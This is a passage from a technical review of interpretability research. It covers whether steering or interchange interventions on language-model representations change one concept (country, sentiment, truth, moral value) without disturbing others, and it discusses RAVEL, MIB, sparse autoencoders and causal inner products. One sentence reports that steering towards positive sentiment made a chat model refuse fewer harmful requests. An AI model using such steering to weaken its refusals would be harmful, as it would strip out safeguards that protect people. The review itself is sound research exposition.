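The reverse exchange, which changes only the continent, is more informative because a model that infers continent from country should still place Paris in France, while a shared representation would put it in Japan. The results for Llama2-7B show some asymmetry of this kind. On new cities, the continent subspace from plain DAS had an Iso of 67.3 and the country subspace only 30.1, although their Cause scores were similar (86.4 and 83.8). This is weak evidence because each Iso combines five attributes and the link between country and language also lowers the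 score for country.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested only country and continent, a pair in which the first entails the second. They trained DAS to change a city's country while keeping its continent, and separately to change its continent while keeping its country. At layer 1, the first intervention made the model give the source city's country in 94% of cases and keep the original continent in 93%. The second made it give the source city's continent in 94% and keep the original country in 99%. The results at layer 5 were nearly the same.

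GPT-2 small can thus place a city in Japan when asked about its country and in Europe when asked about its continent. The model probably uses the city's name to recall each fact separately, rather than computing one from the other. The test asks the two questions in separate prompts, so the model never has to give the contradictory answers together.

But only 40 cities passed the filter, and the random split of city pairs let the same cities appear in both training and test. A rotation of a space with hundreds of dimensions has a lot of freedom in how it arranges 40 cities. On RAVEL's entity split, which is a harder test, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 82.7 for country but changed the country in only 65.6% of cases.

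A researcher who expects the model to infer the continent from the country should draw an arrow from country to continent in the causal model, which makes "Asia" the correct label. The researcher can also use pairs such as Paris and Rome, which are in different countries on the same continent, so that a change of continent is an error under every hypothesis. However, these pairs can't show whether country and continent share a representation, because a shared one would also give "Europe".

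### Results on newer models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes the country, continent and language of cities among its tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested several methods on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Half of the base prompts ask about the exchanged attribute and half about a different one, so a single accuracy figure covers both control and isolation. An intervention that always changes everything, or never changes anything, scores about 50%, plus whatever it gains when the two cities happen to share a value. These are the scores at each method's best layer, in percent:

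| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole-activation patch | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

DAS scores highest in every column, as expected, since it is the only method here that learns its features from the causal model's labels. It separates continent fairly well. Its scores for country are much weaker, since 67% is only about a third of the way from 50% to 100%. The causal model behind these labels has no arrow from country to continent, so a network that infers "Asia" from "Japan" scores lower when the researcher exchanges the country. This may help explain why DAS scores lowest on country in both models, but the link between country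 and language could have the same effect, and we can't tell which is responsible from a single accuracy figure.

Later that year, the organisers of a shared task invited other teams to improve on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team made significant gains on MIB's track for locating causal variables by using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. The higher score is not yet evidence of better separation, because nonlinear maps can score well even on untrained networks.

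#### Sparse autoencoders

The weak result for sparse autoencoders in the table fits what Chaudhary and Geiger found in GPT-2 small. The best of the four autoencoders they tested only matched a mask over ordinary neurons, with a score a little over 70, and the others scored lower. Some of the damage occurred even before any exchange, when they replaced an activation at layer 1 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. One autoencoder preserved 95% of the model's knowledge of the cities and another almost none. A side effect in such a test may therefore come from poor reconstruction rather than from how the model stores the two attributes. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the reconstruction error back to the activation, and the autoencoder latents still did no better overall than neurons.

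The neuron mask separated country from continent poorly. It exchanged 89% of the neurons at layer 1 to change the country, but only 12% to change the continent. In both cases, the country was correct at least 96% of the time and the continent less than half the time, so the average again looked respectable despite the failure on continent.

Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders now use RAVEL mainly through *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for these autoencoders. SAEBench trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then averages the Cause and isolation scores. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), an autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B scored 0.717 over five training runs, with a Cause of 0.698 and an isolation of 0.736. The two scores are close, so the average does not hide a failure on one of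 them, but more than a quarter of the exchanges were still wrong on each. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training penalty that reduces two defects of sparse autoencoders, the splitting of one concept over several latents and the absorption of a general concept into more specific ones. An autoencoder trained with this penalty scored about the same on RAVEL as an ordinary one, so reducing these defects does not necessarily make attributes easier to change one at a time.

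#### HyperDAS

DAS requires a researcher to choose the token where the exchange takes place. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second transformer, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both inputs, then selects the tokens and constructs the subspace to exchange. On Llama3-8B, with a separate network for each entity type, this raised the average Disentangle score from 76.0 for multi-task DAS to 84.7. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8 to 70.8 and Iso from 77.9 to 93.9. But Cause stayed at about 55 for Nobel laureates and 50 for occupations, so roughly half of those exchanges still failed to change the target attribute.

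Such a powerful search can also pass the test without separating the attributes. If the second network can detect which attribute the base prompt is about, it can exchange activations only when that attribute is the target, and would then score well on both Cause and Iso. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the attribute words in the base prompt from the second network.

HyperDAS usually read the attribute from the last token of the source city's name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base city's name. If the model stored the country in one place, HyperDAS should read and write it there. A version trained to treat base and source alike averaged 76.9, and its Cause on verbs fell from 93.0 to 42.3. For cities, with the same constraint, Cause rose to 76.9 and Iso fell only to 90.9. This makes the result for cities more credible than the one for verbs, where much of the score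 depended on the freedom to read in one place and write in another.

When the researchers trained this constrained version on all five entity types at once, it averaged 54.8. Its Iso was about 98 and its Cause about 12, so it had mostly learned to leave the model's output unchanged. Latitude and longitude, one of the hard pairs from 2024, were hard to separate in the newer model too. The vectors from which HyperDAS builds their subspaces were highly similar.

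## Do directions that look separate also act separately?

Two concept directions at right angles can still interfere. The angle predicts whether changing one concept will affect the other only when the network reads the second concept along the direction the researcher found for it, which is often not the case. So although the angle takes almost no time to compute, researchers can't rely on it to skip most of the thousands of interventions that benchmarks like RAVEL need to measure how far one attribute can change without another.

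### Which angle predicts a side effect

Let h be an activation, v_A a unit vector along the direction of concept A, and g_B a readout of concept B, such as a log-odds difference. Steering moves the activation from h to h + αv_A, so entry i of the activation changes by α times entry i of v_A. The readout responds to that entry at the rate ∂g_B/∂h_i. For a small α, the contributions of all the entries simply add up:

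g_B(h + αv_A) − g_B(h) ≈ α Σ_i v_A,i (∂g_B/∂h_i) = α v_A·∇g_B

The gradient of B's readout, ∇g_B, points in the direction in which the readout rises fastest. Because v_A has length one, the side effect equals α‖∇g_B‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between v_A and this gradient. B's concept direction, v_B, does not appear in the formula. For larger steps, the curvature of g_B adds further terms. The same formula covers an interchange along v_A, where α is the source's value along v_A minus the base's.

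Orthogonal directions can interfere even in two dimensions. Let A be sentiment and B be topic, and suppose that changing the input's sentiment moves the activation along v_A = (1, 0), while changing the topic moves the activation along v_B = (0, 1). Suppose also that the later layers compute the topic as g_B = 0.5x + y, perhaps because sentiment was a useful clue to topic in the training text. The gradient of g_B is then (0.5, 1). The table shows the effect of a step of length 2 in each of three directions.

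| Direction of the step | Cosine with v_B | Change in g_B |
|---|---|---|
| v_B = (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| v_A = (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| u = (0.89, −0.45) | −0.45 | 0 |

The sentiment step is at right angles to v_B, yet it changes the topic readout half as much as a topic step does. The step along u has no effect on the readout, even though it is not at right angles to v_B. Researchers usually find v_B by averaging activations over inputs, which shows how inputs move the activation. The gradient of the readout depends on how the later layers respond, which averaging doesn't measure, so it may not point along v_B.

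Directions that look separate also act separately when the later layers read B with a dot product along v_B itself. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that, with this readout, a component along one of two perpendicular directions adds nothing to the value read along the other.

If the readout is nonlinear, the gradient also varies between inputs. In Model B from the truth and sentiment example, sentiment is the product of warm wording and truth, S = w × T. Suppose a layer stores wording and truth on perpendicular axes, and later layers multiply them. A step of α along the truth axis then changes sentiment by αw, which is α for a warm statement and zero for a cold one. A researcher who tested only cold statements would conclude that changing truth does not affect sentiment.

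Orthogonality doesn't guarantee that two concepts vary independently in the data. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with activations spread evenly over a sphere. If the sphere has radius 1, an activation with the value 0.9 along one axis can have at most 0.44 along any perpendicular axis, so each value limits the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that orthogonality alone also doesn't guarantee independence under intervention throughout a network, and proposes a stricter condition, "representational independence", that accounts for the effects of later layers.

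### An inner product built for separable concepts

At the final layer, a language model scores each candidate word y with the dot product λ·γ(y), where λ is the final activation for the text so far and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Their gradient with respect to λ is γ(queen) − γ(king) for every text, so the first-order formula is exact for steps of any size.

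In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) developed a theory of concept directions. They specify a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French meet this condition, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because the two can't vary independently. Causal separability in this sense depends on the concepts and the words that express them, not on what a network does when someone intervenes on it.

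In this theory, each concept has two directions. The readout direction γ_A is the common direction of the differences between paired word vectors. The intervention direction λ_A is the direction in which the final activation moves when the text changes from, say, "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that λ_A·γ_B = 0 whenever B is causally separable from A, so steering along λ_A leaves the log-odds of B unchanged. In the first-order formula, this means that the step is perpendicular to the gradient. The result depends on defining λ_A using only pairs of texts that change the odds of A without changing those of any concept separable from A, so it describes what a clean intervention looks like if one exists.

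The theorem concerns the angle between an intervention direction and a readout direction. The ordinary angle between two readout directions has no such meaning, because it can change while the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose the gender readout is (1, 0) and the language readout is (0, 1). If we replace every word vector (x, y) with (x + y, y) and every text vector (a, b) with (a, b − a), all the dot products stay the same, so the model gives every word the same probability as before. But the language readout is now (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the gender readout. A step that changes only gender is now (1, −1), while a step along the gender readout would also change the language. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer either version.

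Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with what they call a causal inner product, which is any inner product that makes the readout directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch presents this orthogonality as a requirement that the researchers put in, and says the ordinary dot product generally doesn't meet it. To find an inner product that does, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept has no correlation with its value on a separable one. For example, learning that the word is French gives almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions. The researchers choose the simplest option:

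⟨γ, γ'⟩_C = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ'

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Using its inverse in the inner product is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. The inverse also gives a vector for steering concept A, λ_A = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_A. If we add α times this vector to the final activation, the readout of B changes by α λ_A·γ_B, which equals α⟨γ_A, γ_B⟩_C. The causal inner product of A and B is therefore the off-target effect on B of steering A with α = 1 at the final layer.

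The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 27 concepts, including verb endings, gender, capitalisation and several pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense: verb concepts overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with contrasts between languages that capitalise differently. For the text "Long live the", increasing the step in the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The same kind of step left the log-odds of "King" over "king" roughly constant.

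### Whitening can make almost anything orthogonal

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, argues that directions come out nearly orthogonal after whitening almost automatically. It repeats a follow-up paper's analysis of concept hierarchies in Gemma-2B on cases where the analysis should have failed. Joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although we would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random objects also came out nearly orthogonal, as did concepts in a model with random, untrained word vectors.

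They explain that if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal, so any categories we invented would pass. Real models have far more words than dimensions, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are still nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√n in n dimensions. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022. We would expect values around this size for concepts that the model never learned.

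In the steering experiment's "queen" example, the side effect is indeed missing, because a small causal inner product means a small change in the log-odds. But the two are the same quantity, so the experiment can't independently confirm the geometry. An untrained final layer should also permit such steps. The result shows that, just before the model picks a word, a step can change one concept with little effect on the other. It gives little evidence about how earlier layers organise the two concepts, and Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers.

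The method also doesn't work for some of the concepts people most want to separate. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that no particular word pairs express truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. The LessWrong critics give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Even so, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of papers use the hypothesis mainly as an untested assumption to justify probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

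### Are languages separate inside a multilingual model?

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to languages, which are a harder case because they share words, spelling and history. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). These eight languages give 28 pairwise contrasts, such as English to French. They added three concepts unrelated to language identity and analysed all 31 in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

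For each contrast, the researchers collected translation pairs whose words are single tokens in each model, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. They checked whether each pair lined up with the direction computed from the other pairs. Most contrasts passed clearly, though Dutch and Swedish were less distinct. They also projected Wikipedia passages onto the directions. Directions involving French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not. The Italian-to-Portuguese direction also partly separated them, although the test included neither Italian nor Portuguese passages.

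Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can produce this result in high-dimensional spaces, so they base their argument on the contrasts that overlapped more. These tended to involve related languages, a pattern that random vectors would not produce. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, as they had in Llama-2, which is unsurprising because German capitalises every noun. Some of the overlap may therefore come from spelling conventions and shared strings of letters.

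The paper also reports that the languages of one family form the corners of a simplex (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle), and that this simplex is roughly orthogonal to the direction for the family as a whole. This is weaker evidence, because the LessWrong critics also found simplices for categories of random objects.

As a final check, the researchers added each direction to the model's representation of a text, scaled by multipliers from 0 to 1. The log-odds of the target words generally rose with the multiplier, as the theory predicts. Control over generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the model splits words into tokens. Marinov and colleagues suggest that overlap between languages could help engineers predict when a safety filter written for English will also affect Spanish. This is plausible, but they do not report whether steering had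 larger side effects for contrasts with more overlap.

### When orthogonality does help

There are conditions under which making directions more orthogonal should reduce interference. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse a model in which an activation is a sum of feature directions f_1, f_2 and so on, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and in which the network reads each strength with a dot product along the same direction. If we raise feature j by δ, the value read for feature k changes by δ f_j·f_k. They prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the output, averaged over features. The part of this limit that comes from the intervention is proportional to

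δ²(d − 1)μ

where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared dot product between two different features.

If there are more features than dimensions, some features must overlap. The Welch bound implies that with d features in m dimensions, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least d/m − 1 on average. With ten times as many features as dimensions, this average is at least 9, so the total interference can be large even if each overlap is tiny.

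Miller and colleagues then tried to approach this ideal in a real model. They retrained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, adding a penalty for overlap between the latents' directions. They inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it on math word problems. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap and did not significantly change the model's accuracy on a standard set of school math problems. In one test, they swapped the feature for "Mike" with a feature for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year. They report that the penalty made interventions on 12 features for first names more isolated.

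The fine-tuning probably matters as much as the penalty. All information had to pass through the autoencoder, so the later layers could learn to read the features along the directions it provides. That brings the network closer to satisfying the theorem's assumption. A researcher who finds two orthogonal directions in an ordinary model has no assurance that later layers read the features this way. The readouts were also narrow, checking only whether the model still solved the problem and used the new name.

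### Four concepts, steered one at a time

Geometry can also predict how reliably steering changes the target behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering direction. But this result covers only the effect on the target behaviour, and a direction that controls its own concept well can still disturb others.

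Mueller and colleagues measured both effects in a study of sentiment, domain, voice and tense. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar that labels every sentence for all four concepts. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, about science and positive. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three and domain has four (news, science, fantasy and other). The researchers could control how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together.

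Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Every kind had a high disentanglement score, a correlational measure that is 1 when a feature helps predict only one concept. Simple classifiers could also recover all four concepts from the features. The main defect was that the autoencoders split each concept over many features, so a classifier typically needed about ten of them to perform best. The team therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change the others.

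For each value of each concept, they selected the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its maximum in the training data. As in MIB, they added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back. Probes at the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Let S_ij be the change in value j when the researchers steer the feature for value i. The two main scores are

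selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

independence of concept value i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|

where j runs over the values of the other concepts only. Selectivity falls when one feature moves many concepts. Independence falls when many features move one concept.

Neither denominator includes the on-target effect, so the scores are not percentages and can exceed 1. If steering the science feature changes science by 4 and everything else by a total of 2, its selectivity is 2. A score of 0.25 means that the off-target changes add up to four times the on-target change. For science, that total covers seven values (two of voice, two of tense and three of sentiment), so the average off-target change is 4/7, or about 57%, of the on-target one. At a selectivity of 0.84, it is about 17%. The same side effect can count twice, because a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from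 the present. Testing more concepts would lower the scores further, so we can't compare these scores with those from a different set of concepts.

The third measure, disjointness, is whether two features act without interacting. The researchers steered two features separately, added their effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The features are disjoint if the sum equals the joint effect. The table gives results for autoencoders trained on data in which science and positive sentiment had a correlation of only 0.1. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of activations. The last column shows how well the sums predicted the joint effects on science and on positive sentiment, where an R² of 1 is a perfect prediction.

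| Model | Autoencoder | Selectivity, mean (best) | Independence, mean (best) | Additivity, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M | Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M | Sparse shift | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-K | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.98–0.99 |
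| Gemma-2-2B | Sparse shift | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) | 1.00 |

Steering raised the target concept, but the side effects depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. On Pythia-70M, mean selectivity was almost three times as high for Top-K as for ReLU. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 had no consistent effect, as Top-K selectivity fell to 0.53 on Pythia but rose to 0.67 on Gemma.

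The first-order formula predicts both near-perfect additivity and poor selectivity whenever the readout is close to linear. If we add steps a and b together, a linear readout changes by a·∇g + b·∇g, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects, whatever the angle between the steps and the gradient. Additivity therefore can't show that either step leaves the concept unchanged. Mueller and colleagues likewise conclude that showing two features don't interact is not enough to establish that they control separate concepts.

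Features can have good correlational scores but poor selectivity for a similar reason. An autoencoder uses one set of weights to compute how active a feature is and another to write the feature back into the activation. The disentanglement score depends on the first set, but steering moves the activation along a direction from the second. The autoencoder's training doesn't keep that direction at right angles to the gradients of other concepts.

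The researchers also tried choosing features by their estimated influence on the probe instead of by correlation. The on-target effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. This procedure favors a large v_A·∇g_A but does not limit v_A·∇g_B.

### How much of the entanglement is in the model?

The selectivity and independence scores all come from setting a feature to five times its maximum, a value that no training sentence produced. The study also used multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, but only to test additivity. It does not report whether selectivity improves at values that real sentences produce.

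Almost all the evidence also comes from probes. On ordinary sentences, each probe identified its own concept accurately and was at chance on the others, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that the probes did not cause the side effects. This check is useful but incomplete, because an accurate probe can put weight on directions in which natural activations hardly vary, as the plain regression probe did in the small transformer. A large steering vector along such a direction will change the probe's score.

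The appendix includes a few samples of text the models generated. Gemma-2-2B continued "Once upon a time," with a story about pencils. When steered towards science, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder, which is clearly an on-target effect. The researchers also found that features from autoencoders trained on perfectly correlated concepts tended to change several properties of the text at once. They did not count how often steering changed the voice, tense or sentiment of generated text, so we don't know how closely the probe scores reflect what the models write.

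The way a transformer adds up its layers raises a further problem. The final activation is the activation at the steered layer, h, plus everything the later layers add, which we can call u(h). If we add a vector a at the steered layer, a probe for B with weights w_B changes by

w_B·a + w_B·[u(h + a) − u(h)]

The first term is a direct route from the added vector to the probe. It can be large even if no later layer responds to a at all. Only the second term reflects what the later layers do with the change. (If the model normalises the final activation before the probe reads it, the direct term is rescaled but does not disappear.)

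Mueller and colleagues do not measure how much the direct route contributed here, so it can only be inferred. The direct route would produce near-perfect additivity because its contribution is exactly linear in a, but later layers that respond almost linearly would produce it too. The case is clearer for the sparse shift autoencoders, which the researchers trained on the final layer, where the probes also sit. They trained the other autoencoders on the middle layer. If they steered with the sparse shift autoencoders and read the probes at the same point, no later layers came between, and the whole effect was the direct term. Additivity should then be perfect, and it was 1.00 in every test of these autoencoders. Their low selectivity would then reflect only the angle between a steering vector and a probe's weights.

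A researcher could separate the two terms by subtracting a from the final activation before applying the probe, or by computing w_B·a and comparing it with the total change. Measuring the model's word probabilities instead would not remove the direct route, because the model also computes those from dot products between the word vectors and the final activation. But a direct effect on those probabilities changes what the model is likely to write, which may not be true of a direct effect on a probe.

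## What have these tests found for truth, sentiment, emotion and moral values?

Voice and tense are convenient concepts for testing separability, but it matters little if a model confuses them. It matters more if a model confuses truth with what people want to hear, or moral goodness with good writing. Researchers have intervened on language models' representations of truth, sentiment, emotion and moral value, but they have not always measured whether the interventions also changed other concepts.

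### Truth and sentiment, one at a time

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark showed in *The Geometry of Truth* that shifting activations along a truth direction could make a language model classify false statements as true and vice versa. They measured how the model classified each statement, so their results don't show whether the shift also changed how the model represented the statement's tone. The film-review experiments by Tigges and colleagues likewise changed the model's representation of sentiment and measured the effect on sentiment.

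In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues found that steering a chat model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals in training data are seldom cheerful, so the model may have learned to associate cheerful replies with compliance. It could then represent sentiment and harmfulness separately and still comply more often when steered towards positive sentiment. Alternatively, the sentiment direction itself may have included some willingness to comply.

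Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered both truth and sentiment in the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle. For truth, they measured how much higher the model scored the true answer than the best false one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive over negative words after Yelp reviews. They set the steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. This kept a direction from having a larger effect just because it disturbed the model more.

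In every model, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it. The best truth probe scored a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time, but steering along it moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between the average activations of true and false answers. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages. The mismatch between detecting and changing a concept is one more reason not to predict side effects from the angle between two probes.

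The Wikipedia check measures only the total size of an intervention's side effect. Two interventions with the same total could still change the model's sentiment by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker had directions and readouts for both truth and sentiment in the same models, but they measured each concept only after steering that same concept.

### Moral value affects ratings of grammar and price

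*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) measured across concepts. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set kept the actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, one narrator donates a kidney and notices either a cheap or an expensive watch on the nurse's wrist. Moral value therefore varied independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

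People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.46. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a correct one about paying for clean water projects. Morality affected its grammar ratings, but grammatical errors did not lower its moral ratings. Some newer models separate morality from grammar but not from price. GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with human moral ratings, while its price ratings had a correlation of 0.46.

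To test the cause, Cho and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 48 sentences about bad deeds from the average on 48 about good deeds. This gave them a morality direction v. They then changed the activations at one layer, at every token, while the model gave its ratings:

h' = h − 2(v·h)v

The intervention subtracts (v·h)v twice, which reverses the sign of the moral component and keeps its size, so the strength of the intervention depends on the activation. The researchers chose to reverse the component because removing it, by subtracting (v·h)v once, did not reliably change moral ratings.

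In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. It also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to human ones. At the best layer, it raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated attributes, such as the sizes of animals, did not change consistently. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B.

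They conclude that moral information was interfering with the other two judgements. The off-target effect supports this, but interference alone doesn't explain the improvement. Suppose the grammar rating is g + km, where g is the true grammar score, m is a moral score uncorrelated with g, and k is the strength of the interference. Reversing m gives g − km, which correlates with g exactly as well as before. The rating improves only if the reversal cancels some moral influence that reaches the rating by another route, or if the later layers respond nonlinearly. In the first case, the vector carries only part of the moral information that affects grammar ratings.

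Human judgements don't show this coupling, and the concepts are uncorrelated in the test sentences, but the coupling could still come from the training text. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and purchases. They also considered whether the model just rates anything unusual lower, since immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both rare. When they matched sentences for how predictable they were to the model, the correlation was still 0.40. The representations also overlapped in versions of the models without post-training, so the overlap does not require training on human feedback.

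The geometry would have been a poor guide here too. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the sentences' positions along the moral and economic directions was positive in early layers but −0.80 at layer 17.

### Is a moral direction more than a positive one?

A direction computed from good and bad deeds might carry general approval rather than anything specifically moral. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) controls for this by estimating one direction from histories of moral conduct and another from histories that are favourable but morally irrelevant. It then adds each at the same strength and measures how likely the model is to choose the moral action. The moral direction had the larger effect on the log-odds in 15 of 16 combinations of model and steering sign. The moral direction therefore carries more than approval, but the comparison does not show how much approval it also carries.

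*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a statement concerns morality from whether the act it describes is acceptable. The direction for the first is the average activation on moral statements minus the average on statements about other norms. In all 14 models, adding this direction three quarters of the way through the network raised the probability of moral words after the phrase "is a matter of" by 6 to 39 percentage points. The probability rose for moral statements, statements about other norms and purely descriptive statements.

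When the prompt asked for a judgement instead, the same direction made the model judge all three kinds of statement less favourably, and the effect was not consistently larger for the moral ones. The direction also pointed partly away from the one for acceptability, with cosines from −0.01 to −0.47. The model thus became somewhat more disapproving when it treated something as a moral matter. This may reflect ordinary usage, since people tend to bring up morality when they think someone has done wrong.

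Random directions can also change moral judgements. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steers a Qwen model along directions for rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. At a strength of 40, one of these changed the difference between the answer logits by 1.715 on average, while two random directions of the same length changed it by 0.778 and 0.640, about 40% as much. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered three models towards saying "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the intended direction raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

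Some studies check for side effects with standard benchmarks. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) steered along three moral directions at eleven strengths and tested general knowledge, language understanding and moral judgement. Steering along the direction for relationships between people barely changed accuracy on moral judgement, while steering along those for consequences and emotions lowered it at higher strengths. Such benchmarks detect broad damage but could miss a shift from one value to another that doesn't change the number of correct answers.

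#### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models along directions for these foundations and found predictable shifts in the matching moral behaviour. They describe the foundations as partly disentangled. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured only the geometry of probe directions, using a version of the theory with six foundations. The six directions had a mean cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. People's concerns about the different foundations are also correlated, as Yu and colleagues note, so the overlap between the directions may reflect that correlation.

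How separate the foundations look also depends on how researchers compute their directions. Yu and colleagues sometimes subtract the average activation for the other foundations, which largely cancels whatever all of them share but can also make perpendicular directions partly oppose each other. If five foundations have perpendicular directions of equal length, and we subtract the average of the other four from each, any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine of −0.25. Steering towards care then also steers slightly away from fairness. In other cases, the study subtracts the average for violations of ordinary social norms instead, which avoids this problem.

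### Sadness raises anger and lowers happiness

When steering a model towards one emotion also changes another, that side effect might be correct. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They steered one emotion at a time and measured the change in all six ratings. Steering towards sadness raised the anger rating and lowered the happiness rating.

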